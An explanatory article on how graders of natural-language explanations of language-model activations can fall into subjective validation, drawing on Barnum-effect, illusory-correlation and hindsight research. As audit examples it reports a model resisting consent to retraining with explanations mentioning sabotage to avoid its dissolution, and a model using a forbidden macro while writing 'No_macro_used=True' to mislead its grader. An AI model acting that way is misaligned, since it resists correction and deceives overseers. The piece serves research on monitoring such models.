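# Guarding against subjective validation when judging free-text explanations of model internals

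## Tools that describe a model's internal state in words

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. For most of the field's short history, its results were numbers, graphs and lists of example texts, which a specialist then had to explain. Several newer tools instead describe the inside of a language model in ordinary English. Someone still has to judge whether these descriptions are accurate, and that person may fall into subjective validation, an error psychologists know from horoscopes and psychic readings. Subjective validation means accepting a statement as accurate because one can find a way in which it fits, without checking whether it would fit other cases equally well.

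A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for that token position, called an activation. Everything the model uses to choose its next word passes through these activations, including things it never writes down, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them.

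Researchers want a model's internal state described in words partly because the model's own text sometimes gives no clue to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Korean. Descriptions of the activations kept mentioning the foreign language well before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. It is hard to think of a precise question they could have asked beforehand that would have led them there.

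### Labels for neurons and features

The earliest of these tools label a component of the model rather than describe single activations. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a unit that produces one number for each token. They showed GPT-4 the passages on which a given neuron responded most strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short phrase for what the passages had in common. To test the phrase, they had another language model, the "simulator", predict from the phrase alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real responses. Most scores were poor. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

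Part of the problem is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short phrase can describe it accurately. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature tends to respond to fewer unrelated things than a neuron does, and researchers label features with the same procedure.

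A label of this kind has the advantage of being testable. It covers a component's behaviour on every text, so a bad label will make wrong predictions somewhere, and anyone can count them. Feldhus and Kopf point out, though, that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns. A label can also pass by naming something that merely correlates with what the feature responds to. Even so, the test gives a label a definite way to fail, while a paragraph of prose about a single activation has no such test built in.

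### Models that answer questions about activations

The next family of tools feeds the activation itself to a language model. This model, called a verbalizer, describes the activation or answers questions about it. The text it produces is called an explanation and usually consists of several separate claims.

Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no extra training. The researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another, using a prompt designed to get the model to put the inserted material into words. Off-the-shelf models can do this to some extent. Pan and colleagues got further in 2024 with LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. In one item from their dataset, the user asks the assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The training question is how the assistant engages the user,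 and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Nobody has independent knowledge of what the activation contains, so the trainers base the correct answers on what the text of the conversation makes likely.

Activation oracles (AOs) take this approach and broaden the training. In its account of the method, Anthropic describes a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens. The researcher adds one activation from the target model to the oracle's own internal values at each placeholder, and the prompt names the layer the activations came from. Training mixes three tasks:

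- questions about a model's behaviour under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate (Pan and colleagues' data);
- yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, for instance whether a text is positive in tone;
- predicting the text just before or just after the token where the activation came from, which needs no labels and so can use almost any text.

In one test, researchers trained a model to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They then gave the oracle the model's activations at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?" On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, although they had trained only on activations from the original model, before it was taught a secret.

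Experimenters can check an oracle's answer about a secret word because they know the word. Anthropic's own warning is about cases where they don't know the answer. A target model might have represented several facts about a user without ever combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle practiced in guessing demographics could combine them itself and answer "Irish", which would reflect the oracle's understanding rather than the target's. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One of their oracles, given a query about bypassing electronic locks, made up a confident story about memorable brand names.

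### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) removes the question. It pairs a verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the original activation from the verbalizer's text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026.

The researchers first run the target model over a large body of text and record activations at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model. They scale each activation to length one.

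Training begins with a warm start, because a fresh copy of the target model has not been trained on inputs in which one of its own mid-layer activations replaces a word, and it outputs nonsense when given one. The researchers cut text snippets off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The prompt tells Claude to focus on what such a model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends, wording the researchers acknowledge is leading. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The style of NLA explanations, including their tendency to describe what a model expects or attends to, therefore starts out as Claude's guess from reading the text.

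In the main phase the two models train together. The verbalizer is a full copy of the target, with a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, stands in for one token. It writes a handful of short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off at the layer under study. It reads the explanation, and a simple learned transformation turns its state at the last token into a guess at the original activation. Writing $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the explanation, $AV$ for the verbalizer and $AR$ for the reconstructor, training tries to make this average squared error small:

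$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sample of words and the error does not flow back through it smoothly. It writes several explanations of the same activation, each explanation gets a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error, and training makes explanations like the high-reward ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that only the warm start and this penalty keep the text in readable English. The reconstruction error does not measure readability, and in early runs without a warm start the text sometimes decayed into gibberish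 while reconstruction improved.

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. The warm start alone scores roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

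Other groups have adopted this method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the open model Qwen3-8B, with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states the objective in terms of the angle between the two activations, which is equivalent to squared distance for vectors of length one.

The reconstruction score compares one list of numbers with another, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences produced in between are true. A grader, who may be a person or a language model, has to decide whether an explanation is accurate.

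### What a grader can check

Some claims in an explanation are about the input text, so the grader can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the source. One explanation referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle, but the passage was about Korean historical records and never mentioned that work. Specific claims that the source text contradicts or does not support are confabulations, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce many of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, calls such errors easy to catch, which is fair as long as someone checks the claims against the text.

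Other claims are about the model's cognition, such as that it suspects a test, plans a rhyme or doubts a result, and there is no text to check these against. Sometimes a slower method can be used to check them instead. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without comment. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this explanation. In other experiments, researchers know the answer in advance because they train a model to have a hidden motive, then grade whether an auditor finds it.

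Neither option is available for most of what auditors want to know. A production model has no planted motive to compare with, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a model's belief about being tested is unobservable. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the advice to confirm an NLA's suggestions by other means works best for ordinary behaviour and fails for hidden aims and deception, which are what people most want the tool for.

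Readers could also easily mistake a grader's reliability for the accuracy of the explanations it grades. In the work on test awareness, a language model read explanations from 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation treated the situation as an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader can tell when an explanation talks about being tested, but it doesn't show whether the model being explained believed it was being tested.

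### How an unearned approval comes about

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86, writes 4,032, then checks its work and corrects the answer to 4,042. A verbalizer reads the activation just after the first answer and outputs "the model is uncertain about its calculation". The grader sees the later correction in the transcript and marks the sentence accurate.

The grader could have matched the same sentence to a different transcript. If the model had been right the first time and checked anyway, the grader would have counted the checking as a sign of doubt. If the model had written the right answer and stopped, the grader could still have supposed that it had unspoken doubts, since the tool is meant to reveal unspoken states. This is subjective validation, because the grader finds a fit each time and never asks what a misfit would look like. The sentence may well be true of this activation, but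 the grader would have approved it in any case, so the approval gives no reason to think that the verbalizer got the sentence from the activation.

An error like this does little harm when a researcher is only collecting ideas to test, but it does more in an audit before release. Anthropic has used NLAs in such audits since Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a Claude model investigated worrying transcripts, mainly using an NLA. It was instructed to look for places where the internal state did not match the stated reasoning. In one simulated session, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and disavowed sabotage, while explanations of the same tokens included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warns against reading this as the model's real stance, because the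 whole conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and a verbalizer might pick up the theme whether or not the model had adopted it. A grader too ready to see a fit would record hidden hostility that may not exist, and would miss a real problem if the explanation were reassuring.

By November 2026, judgements of fit were contributing to headline figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scores audit transcripts from 1 to 10 on the evidence from interpretability tools. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

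## Why vague descriptions are rated accurate

Psychologists have studied subjective validation since the 1940s, using descriptions of people rather than of language models. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a night-club graphologist who offered to read Forer's handwriting. The graphologist claimed his method was scientific because his clients agreed with his readings. Forer suggested that a psychologist could do a reading blindfolded and get just as much agreement, and he tried roughly this on his own students.

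### Forer's classroom experiment

Forer's introductory psychology class had asked to take a personality test he used, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. All 39 students filled it in, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book, for example:

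- "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."
- "Security is one of your major goals in life."
- "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic."

The class had a quiz that day, so Forer could place the students two seats apart without making them suspicious. The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

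Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch a 4 or a 5. Forer printed only the counts, which give mean ratings of 4.26 for the sketch and 4.31 for the test. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one agreed that they were critical of themselves, while only 12 agreed that they had unrealistic aspirations.

The students' ratings of the test are more worrying than their ratings of the sketch. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, which is reasonable, but Forer found no significant relation between the number of statements they accepted and their ratings of the test. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that people need only a minimum of agreement to accept a sketch as a whole, and that they then extend this acceptance to the test that produced it. A researcher who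 trusts the verbalizer after reading a few convincing explanations risks making the same mistake.

Forer also thought that overall ratings would mislead people more than ratings of single statements. This is a good reason to have graders mark each claim in an explanation separately. But doing so doesn't always prevent the error, since his students judged the sketch one statement at a time and still accepted most of it.

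The Barnum effect is readers' tendency to take a statement general enough to be true of almost every case as specific to one. The psychologist Paul Meehl named it in 1956 after the showman P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody.

### What raises acceptance

Many psychologists repeated Forer's experiment with variations, and *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the results. Labeling a profile as personal raises acceptance. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, people who were told that a general profile was specifically for them rated it as more accurate than people who were told that it was generally true of people. Several later experiments agreed, though two found only a nonsignificant trend.

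People also accept favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones. Flattery may not be the whole reason. Snyder and Shenkel pointed out that making a statement more or less favourable also changes how many people it is true of.

The evidence that the type of test affects ratings is weaker. In a 1974 experiment, Snyder gave people identical profiles but told them the profiles came from different sources. The average rating was 4.54 for a projective test, in which a person interprets something ambiguous such as an inkblot, 4.36 for an interview and 4.22 for an objective questionnaire. Other researchers found the same order, but the differences were not significant, although in one of those studies people found their profile deeper when they thought it came from inkblots. In a small comparison by Collins and colleagues, ratings did not differ significantly between a profile from a supposedly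 valid test (4.06) and one from a joke test (3.84).

Some of this plausibly carries over to verbalizers. Each explanation has a label that ties it to one activation, and it comes from a tool that is supposed to reveal the model's internals. A grader might well give "the model is checking its work" more credit for those reasons than if it appeared under the heading "things models often do in arithmetic". Flattery has no obvious counterpart, because the explanation describes the model and not the grader, although a researcher who built the verbalizer may also want the explanation to be right.

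### How a description earns credit it has not deserved

Barnum statements work in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some claims are true of nearly everyone. Forer compares them to the observation that a vertebrate has two eyes, which is correct but doesn't help tell vertebrates apart. How general a claim is depends on the group it describes. One of the examples in Dickson and Kelly's review, "you find that study is not always easy", fits almost any student but would be a more specific claim about a retired plumber. Similarly, "the model is working on code" could be informative about a random conversation but not about one from a collection of coding transcripts.

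Other claims cover both sides of a question. Forer's sketch describes its readers as extroverted at times and introverted at others, and 34 of the 39 students accepted this. A sketch that the psychologist D. G. Paterson used in lunch-club lectures includes the line "You do get depressed at times but you couldn't be called moody", which would be hard for anyone to contradict.

The listener settles the meaning of elastic words after hearing the claim. When a psychic claims to see "a heart problem with a father-figure in your family", the father figure could be a father, a grandfather or an uncle. The heart problem could be almost anything that causes chest pain. A listener who remembers an uncle with angina will take the sentence to be about him, and won't notice that it could have meant someone else.

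A performer can also make many claims and let the audience forget the misses. This is a large part of cold reading, the technique by which psychics and mentalists appear to know a stranger. They make likely guesses, watch for a reaction, follow up whatever gets one and move quickly past the rest. The numbers favour them. Suppose a medium faces a third of an audience of 200 and asks, "Who's Margaret?" If each person knows 150 people, the medium is fishing among about 10,000 acquaintances. More generally, if each of $n$ independent claims has a probability $p$ of fitting any given case, then

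$$P(\text{at least one fits}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a description makes ten claims that each fit one case in five, at least one will fit in 89% of cases. An NLA explanation contains several claims about one activation, and an auditor may read explanations of hundreds of activations, so an impressive match can easily occur by chance.

Memory makes vague descriptions seem even more accurate. In one televised reading, a medium asked why he was "connecting to Bambi", and the guest replied that his own father, a hunter, refused to shoot deer because of the film. In a later interview, the guest marvelled that the medium had known about his father, though the guest had supplied that fact himself. Marking every claim as it is made, including the misses, protects against this error, but not against claims that are true of everyone.

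### True statements that carry no information

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements do fit them, and because they have nothing to compare the statements with. This is a good objection to the usual conclusion from these experiments, that people are gullible. People who are asked whether a description of them is accurate are right to say yes if it is. Almost nobody would accept "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey", because it is false of almost everyone.

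The fault seems to lie in the question people are asked rather than in their judgment. In 1977, Greene asked people whether a general profile was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. They said it was accurate but not unique to them, and realised it would fit their classmates just as well. In 1984, Harris and Greene compared a Barnum profile with one based on people's real scores on an established personality test and one based on those scores reversed. People rated the Barnum profile the most accurate and the least individual.

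The generic profile was rated more accurate than the genuine one. If this holds for verbalizers, a grader who judges explanations only on accuracy could prefer a tool that produces safe generalities to one whose explanations reflect the activation but sometimes get a detail wrong.

In other experiments, however, people who rated "their" profile both for themselves and for people in general thought it fitted themselves better. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people separate accuracy from uniqueness only when the question makes that distinction. A grader given only an accuracy scale is therefore unlikely to consider how well the description fits other cases.

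The difference between truth and information can be put as a number. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation which mentions only that someone lent a book is true of both. To measure whether explanations carry more than this, Lek and colleagues ask a language model a question such as "Who lent the book?" The model, which acts as a judge, sees an explanation but not the source text. They then compare the probability it gives to the correct answer $y$ in two conditions:

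$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p_J(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p_J(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

Here $p_J$ is the judge's probability, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of the right sentence and $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the explanation of the closely related one. If both explanations contain only the fact that someone lent a book, the two probabilities are equal, so the separation is zero. The separation is above zero when an explanation includes who lent the book and who borrowed it.

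Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models. The separation was 0.6–1.1 after the warm start, and a few hundred training updates raised it to 1.2–2.4. A separation of 1.2 means that the judge gives the correct answer about three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one, and 2.4 means about eleven times as much. The explanations therefore carry a good deal of information about their particular source.

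In the finished versions of these NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 78% and 84% of the claims. For four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the figure ranged from 76% to 93%. A correct claim about the model's processing would also count as unsupported if the text didn't state it, so these are not error rates for everything in an explanation. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader of the explanation would get the name wrong but would know that the passage was revealing a person's real name.

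The proportion of true claims in an explanation is a poor measure of how much information a verbalizer has extracted from an activation. A high proportion can be misleading because claims can be true without being informative. Forer's sketch was largely true of his students, but nobody could learn anything about them from it. A low proportion can also mislead, since a reader can still learn a lot from an NLA explanation that is largely false.

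### Barnum statements from activation oracles

Activation oracles often give vague answers. In March 2026, researchers in the MATS training programme published *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which describes their attempts to use the tool on realistic tasks. They took 33 transcripts of Qwen3-32B reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects. At 77 points, they gave the oracle activations and asked about the model's state of mind, such as whether it was uncertain and about what. A Claude Opus model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

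The oracle often answered "The model is uncertain about its calculations". This is almost identical to the sentence in the previous section's multiplication example, and it applies to most problems in mathematics or logic. The oracle had the option, stated in the question, to answer "not sure" if the model was not uncertain.

The other printed answers contain most of the devices of a personality sketch. In one transcript, the model had worked through a long sum with nested brackets, written that it thought it had the right answer, and was about to check it. When asked whether the model was missing any information, the oracle gave an answer that nothing the model did next could disprove: "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information."

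In another transcript, the model was solving a puzzle about who lies and who tells the truth, and had begun to suspect that it had overlooked a constraint. The oracle described the model as uncertain "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions". This is true, but it would be true of nearly anyone stuck on a logic puzzle. The oracle also reported that the model lacked "the specific values of the variables that satisfy all the equations simultaneously". The puzzle has no equations, but a generous grader could treat the three speakers as the variables and their statements as the equations, just as a psychic's client decides which relative a vague statement refers to.

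Partial hits are harder to judge. While the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, some of them identical, the oracle described it as considering "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'". That word wasn't in the problem, but it is a standard textbook example for counting arrangements with repeated items, so the oracle was partly right about the kind of problem. A grader checking whether the oracle recognised the mathematics should give it some credit, but the answer is wrong as a description of what this model was considering. Accepting it as "on the right track" would be the kind of generous judgement that cold readers rely on.

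Other errors were harder to excuse. For a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens, which graders would probably not accept.

The 49.4% figure comes from one oracle, one judge and a modest number of mostly mathematical problems. It also measures how the answers were worded, not how many a human grader would have accepted. But it shows that the problem is common enough to matter. The researchers suggest training oracles to admit uncertainty instead of falling back on safe generalities.

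### Reading explanations for their themes

NLA explanations, by contrast, are full of names, quotations and titles, many of them invented. Anthropic advises reading them for themes and putting little weight on individual claims, unless the same claim appears in the explanations of several tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give evidence for this from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. The model that checked the NLA's claims against the source text also sorted them by specificity, from themes (such as the historical records of the Joseon dynasty) to named entities (such as a Korean king called Jungjong) to details (such as supposed quotations). The source text supported themes more often than details, and even the false claims usually had some connection to it. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across positions were more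 likely to be true.

Broad claims are true of more texts than specific ones are. A verbalizer that ignored the activation and guessed would be right more often with "this is a historical text" than with the name of a king. This must explain some of the advantage of themes, but comparing accuracy alone can't show how much.

Separate evidence suggests that the advantage is partly real. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property directly from an activation, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. After a correction to remove the credit that guessing would earn, the probes recovered the gist of the text about 18% of the time at a single position and specific facts only about 6% of the time. When Dingeto averaged the activations over a passage, recovery of the gist rose to about 50%. The activations therefore seem to hold more about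 a text's general meaning than about its particulars, so a verbalizer that reports names will have to make many of them up.

Anthropic's advice is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to know what a stretch of text is about. Auditors usually know that already and want to know something that the theme leaves open. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this difference using short accounts of conversations, written with the help of a language model, and false versions of each that change one or two claims. Monitors ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. The score runs from 0, for a monitor given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for a perfect ranking.

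Monitors matched accounts to their conversations fairly well, scoring 58% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. When a language model had to distinguish true accounts from slightly false ones using the NLA's explanations, it scored 12% on Qwen and about 25% on another open model, Gemma-3-12B. It scored between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript instead. The explanations kept the topic but lost most of the information needed to make that distinction.

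This matters for cases like the retraining session with Claude Mythos 5, where the explanations mentioned sabotage. "The model is considering sabotage" and "the model is rejecting sabotage" have the same theme. Most other transcripts in a set of tests about autonomy and shutdown have that theme too, so it can be accurate for all of them and still not help an auditor pick out the worrying one.

Repetition is also weaker evidence than it appears. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so ten explanations that mention Korean history are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A phrase might also recur because the verbalizer tends to use it everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their results cover claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking.

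Ignoring the details may also discard useful information. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post from July 2026, trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that about 90% of its specific claims had no support in the text. The post then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and had the reconstructor rebuild the activations from them. Swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.219 on average. Changing the topics and styles while leaving the specifics alone lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name may still convey that the passage names a person, or roughly what sort of company it is about, and a grader who reads only for themes misses this information.

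### Rewarding a verbalizer for true claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an end-to-end experiment that penalized verbalizers during training for making false claims. False claims became rarer, but the researchers think the explanations had become vaguer and more hedged without becoming more informative.

Paired explanations of the same text show how the added penalty changes an NLA's output. One source text announces a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the penalty described an academic event or presentation in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". For a short blurb about indie, folk and psychedelic music, the ordinary NLA invented a blog in Washington DC. The NLA with the penalty produced "Music listing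 involving release or artist context with informal update elements", which is so vague that a reader can hardly fault it or use it.

Training could push a verbalizer toward vague descriptions, because naming the wrong university reduces its reward while saying "likely university setting" does not. Dickson and Kelly described a similar pressure on clinicians, whose clients may praise them more for vague and general interpretations than for accurate and specific ones. A clinician can notice this pressure and resist it, whereas reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the reward more likely.

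The July forum post describes rewarding the NLA for the share of its names, numbers and other specifics that appeared word for word in the source text. This share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 training steps, with no loss of reconstruction. Such a reward gives no credit for vague filler. But a verbalizer could also raise its share by naming fewer things, and exact matching encourages it to copy the input, which an auditor can read without any tool. The result also comes from a single model.

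In the study with the Korean example, the researchers kept the reward for true claims when training their final NLA, but applied it only for 50 extra rounds at the end of ordinary training. Claude Opus saw the source text, four possible continuations and a shuffled group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The researchers added $\beta(s-5)/4$ to the usual reward, with $\beta$ set so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They instructed Claude to give almost no credit to statements that are technically true but empty, and high credit to claims that are specific and correct.

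The share of accurate claims rose substantially in this short phase. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations, but its other results held up. Opus's vagueness rating for the explanations rose from 3.2 to 3.6 despite the instructions. The accuracy measure excludes claims that the judge can't mark as correct or incorrect, so a verbalizer can also improve its score by dropping risky claims, which may explain some of the gain.

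## What a grader who knows the answer adds

Even a specific description can earn credit it doesn't deserve. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers looked at a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script, "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations described this line as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task. That claim would be false of most transcripts. But anyone who has already seen the false line is inclined to believe the explanation, and can't easily tell how much of that belief comes from the explanation and how much from the transcript.

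Psychologists know this problem from research on illusory correlation and hindsight bias. Illusory correlation is seeing a link between two things that are unrelated, or less closely related than one thinks, in the cases one has looked at. Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning it.

### Links that the cases don't contain

In the Draw-a-Person test, a person draws human figures and a clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. In 1967, Chapman and Chapman asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing they associated with which symptoms. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, report that 91% of the psychologists linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had contradicted such links.

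The Chapmans then showed a series of drawings to students who didn't know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had mentioned, and the Chapmans assigned them to the drawings at random, so no feature went with any particular symptom. When asked which features had gone with which symptoms, the students named the same pairings that the clinicians believed they had learned from patients, such as unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with concern about manliness.

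In 1969 the Chapmans repeated this with the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in ten inkblots. They asked clinicians what responses were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatrists still classed as a disorder. Most named responses that mentioned things such as feminine clothing or genitals. The Chapmans then gave undergraduates Rorschach responses paired with statements about the people who gave them, arranged so that the responses and statements were unrelated. The undergraduates reported the same signs as the clinicians.

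Training doesn't seem to help much. In 1976, Dowling and Graham used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire scored on scales such as depression. They paired the names of its scales with statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", so that no statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates saw links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw links for nine.

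People's expectations can bias their judgements even when the data contain a strong correlation in the opposite direction. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, gave people 40 cases, each with a handwritten copy of a recipe and a personality profile said to belong to the writer. Graphologists claim that large handwriting indicates egotism and small handwriting modesty. In the first experiment, the researchers paired handwriting and profiles at random. In the second, they built in nearly perfect correlations (0.98), which agreed with the graphologists' claims for some participants and contradicted them for others, so that large handwriting went with modesty. In both experiments, people's judgements leaned towards the graphologists' claims, even after the researchers adjusted for the actual correlations. King and Koehler traced the error to the meanings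 of the words. "Large" already suggests a big ego, so people expect the link before they see any cases.

A grader of explanations compares one piece of text with another, so the same thing could easily happen. If a transcript shows a model ignoring a tool's output and the explanation mentions deception, the two seem to belong together. Whether the verbalizer mentions deception more often for such transcripts than for others is a separate question, and one that can't be answered by looking only at the matches. Suppose an auditor reads explanations of 100 transcripts:

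| | Model later corrected itself | Model didn't correct itself |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions uncertainty | 40 | 40 |
| Explanation doesn't mention uncertainty | 10 | 10 |

The auditor has seen 40 impressive hits, but the explanations mention uncertainty in 80% of cases whatever the model does next. The auditor needs all four numbers to see this. Watts and colleagues point out that people rely mostly on the top left number, because those cases are memorable and fit what they expected.

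Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to filling in the table for the model that answered English prompts in foreign languages. In each of their five transcripts the model switched to a different language, and a program counted how often the explanations named each language. Mentions of foreign languages other than the one the model would switch to stayed near zero. This test didn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation fitted, and an NLA that mentioned Russian whatever the transcript would have failed it.

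Fear can also distort people's counts. In a 1989 experiment, Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women slides of snakes or spiders, flowers, and mushrooms. A tone, an electric shock or nothing followed each slide, and all the combinations were equally common. Women with a strong fear of the animals overestimated how often a shock followed the animal slides. An auditor who reads hundreds of explanations out of worry about deception may miscount in a similar way.

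### Judging after the outcome is known

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event. One passage was about a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. In it, students read that the Gurkas were few but brave, that the British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff asked them to estimate the same probabilities in light of the information in the passage.

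Students gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average when they weren't told an outcome, and 57.2% when they were told that the British had won. But students told that the Gurkas had won found support for that in the same passage, and gave a Gurka victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who weren't told an outcome. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing the truth.

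The outcome that students believed also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, one group who thought the British had won gave the sentence about learning caution an average relevance rating of 5.78. Students who weren't told an outcome rated it 4.28, and those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. A grader who knows the answer can be influenced in the same way when looking through a transcript for the passage that an explanation "must have meant".

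Graders can't simply ignore what they know. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still rated its probability 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 points found without that instruction. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who hadn't been told the outcome, the effect was 8.7 points.

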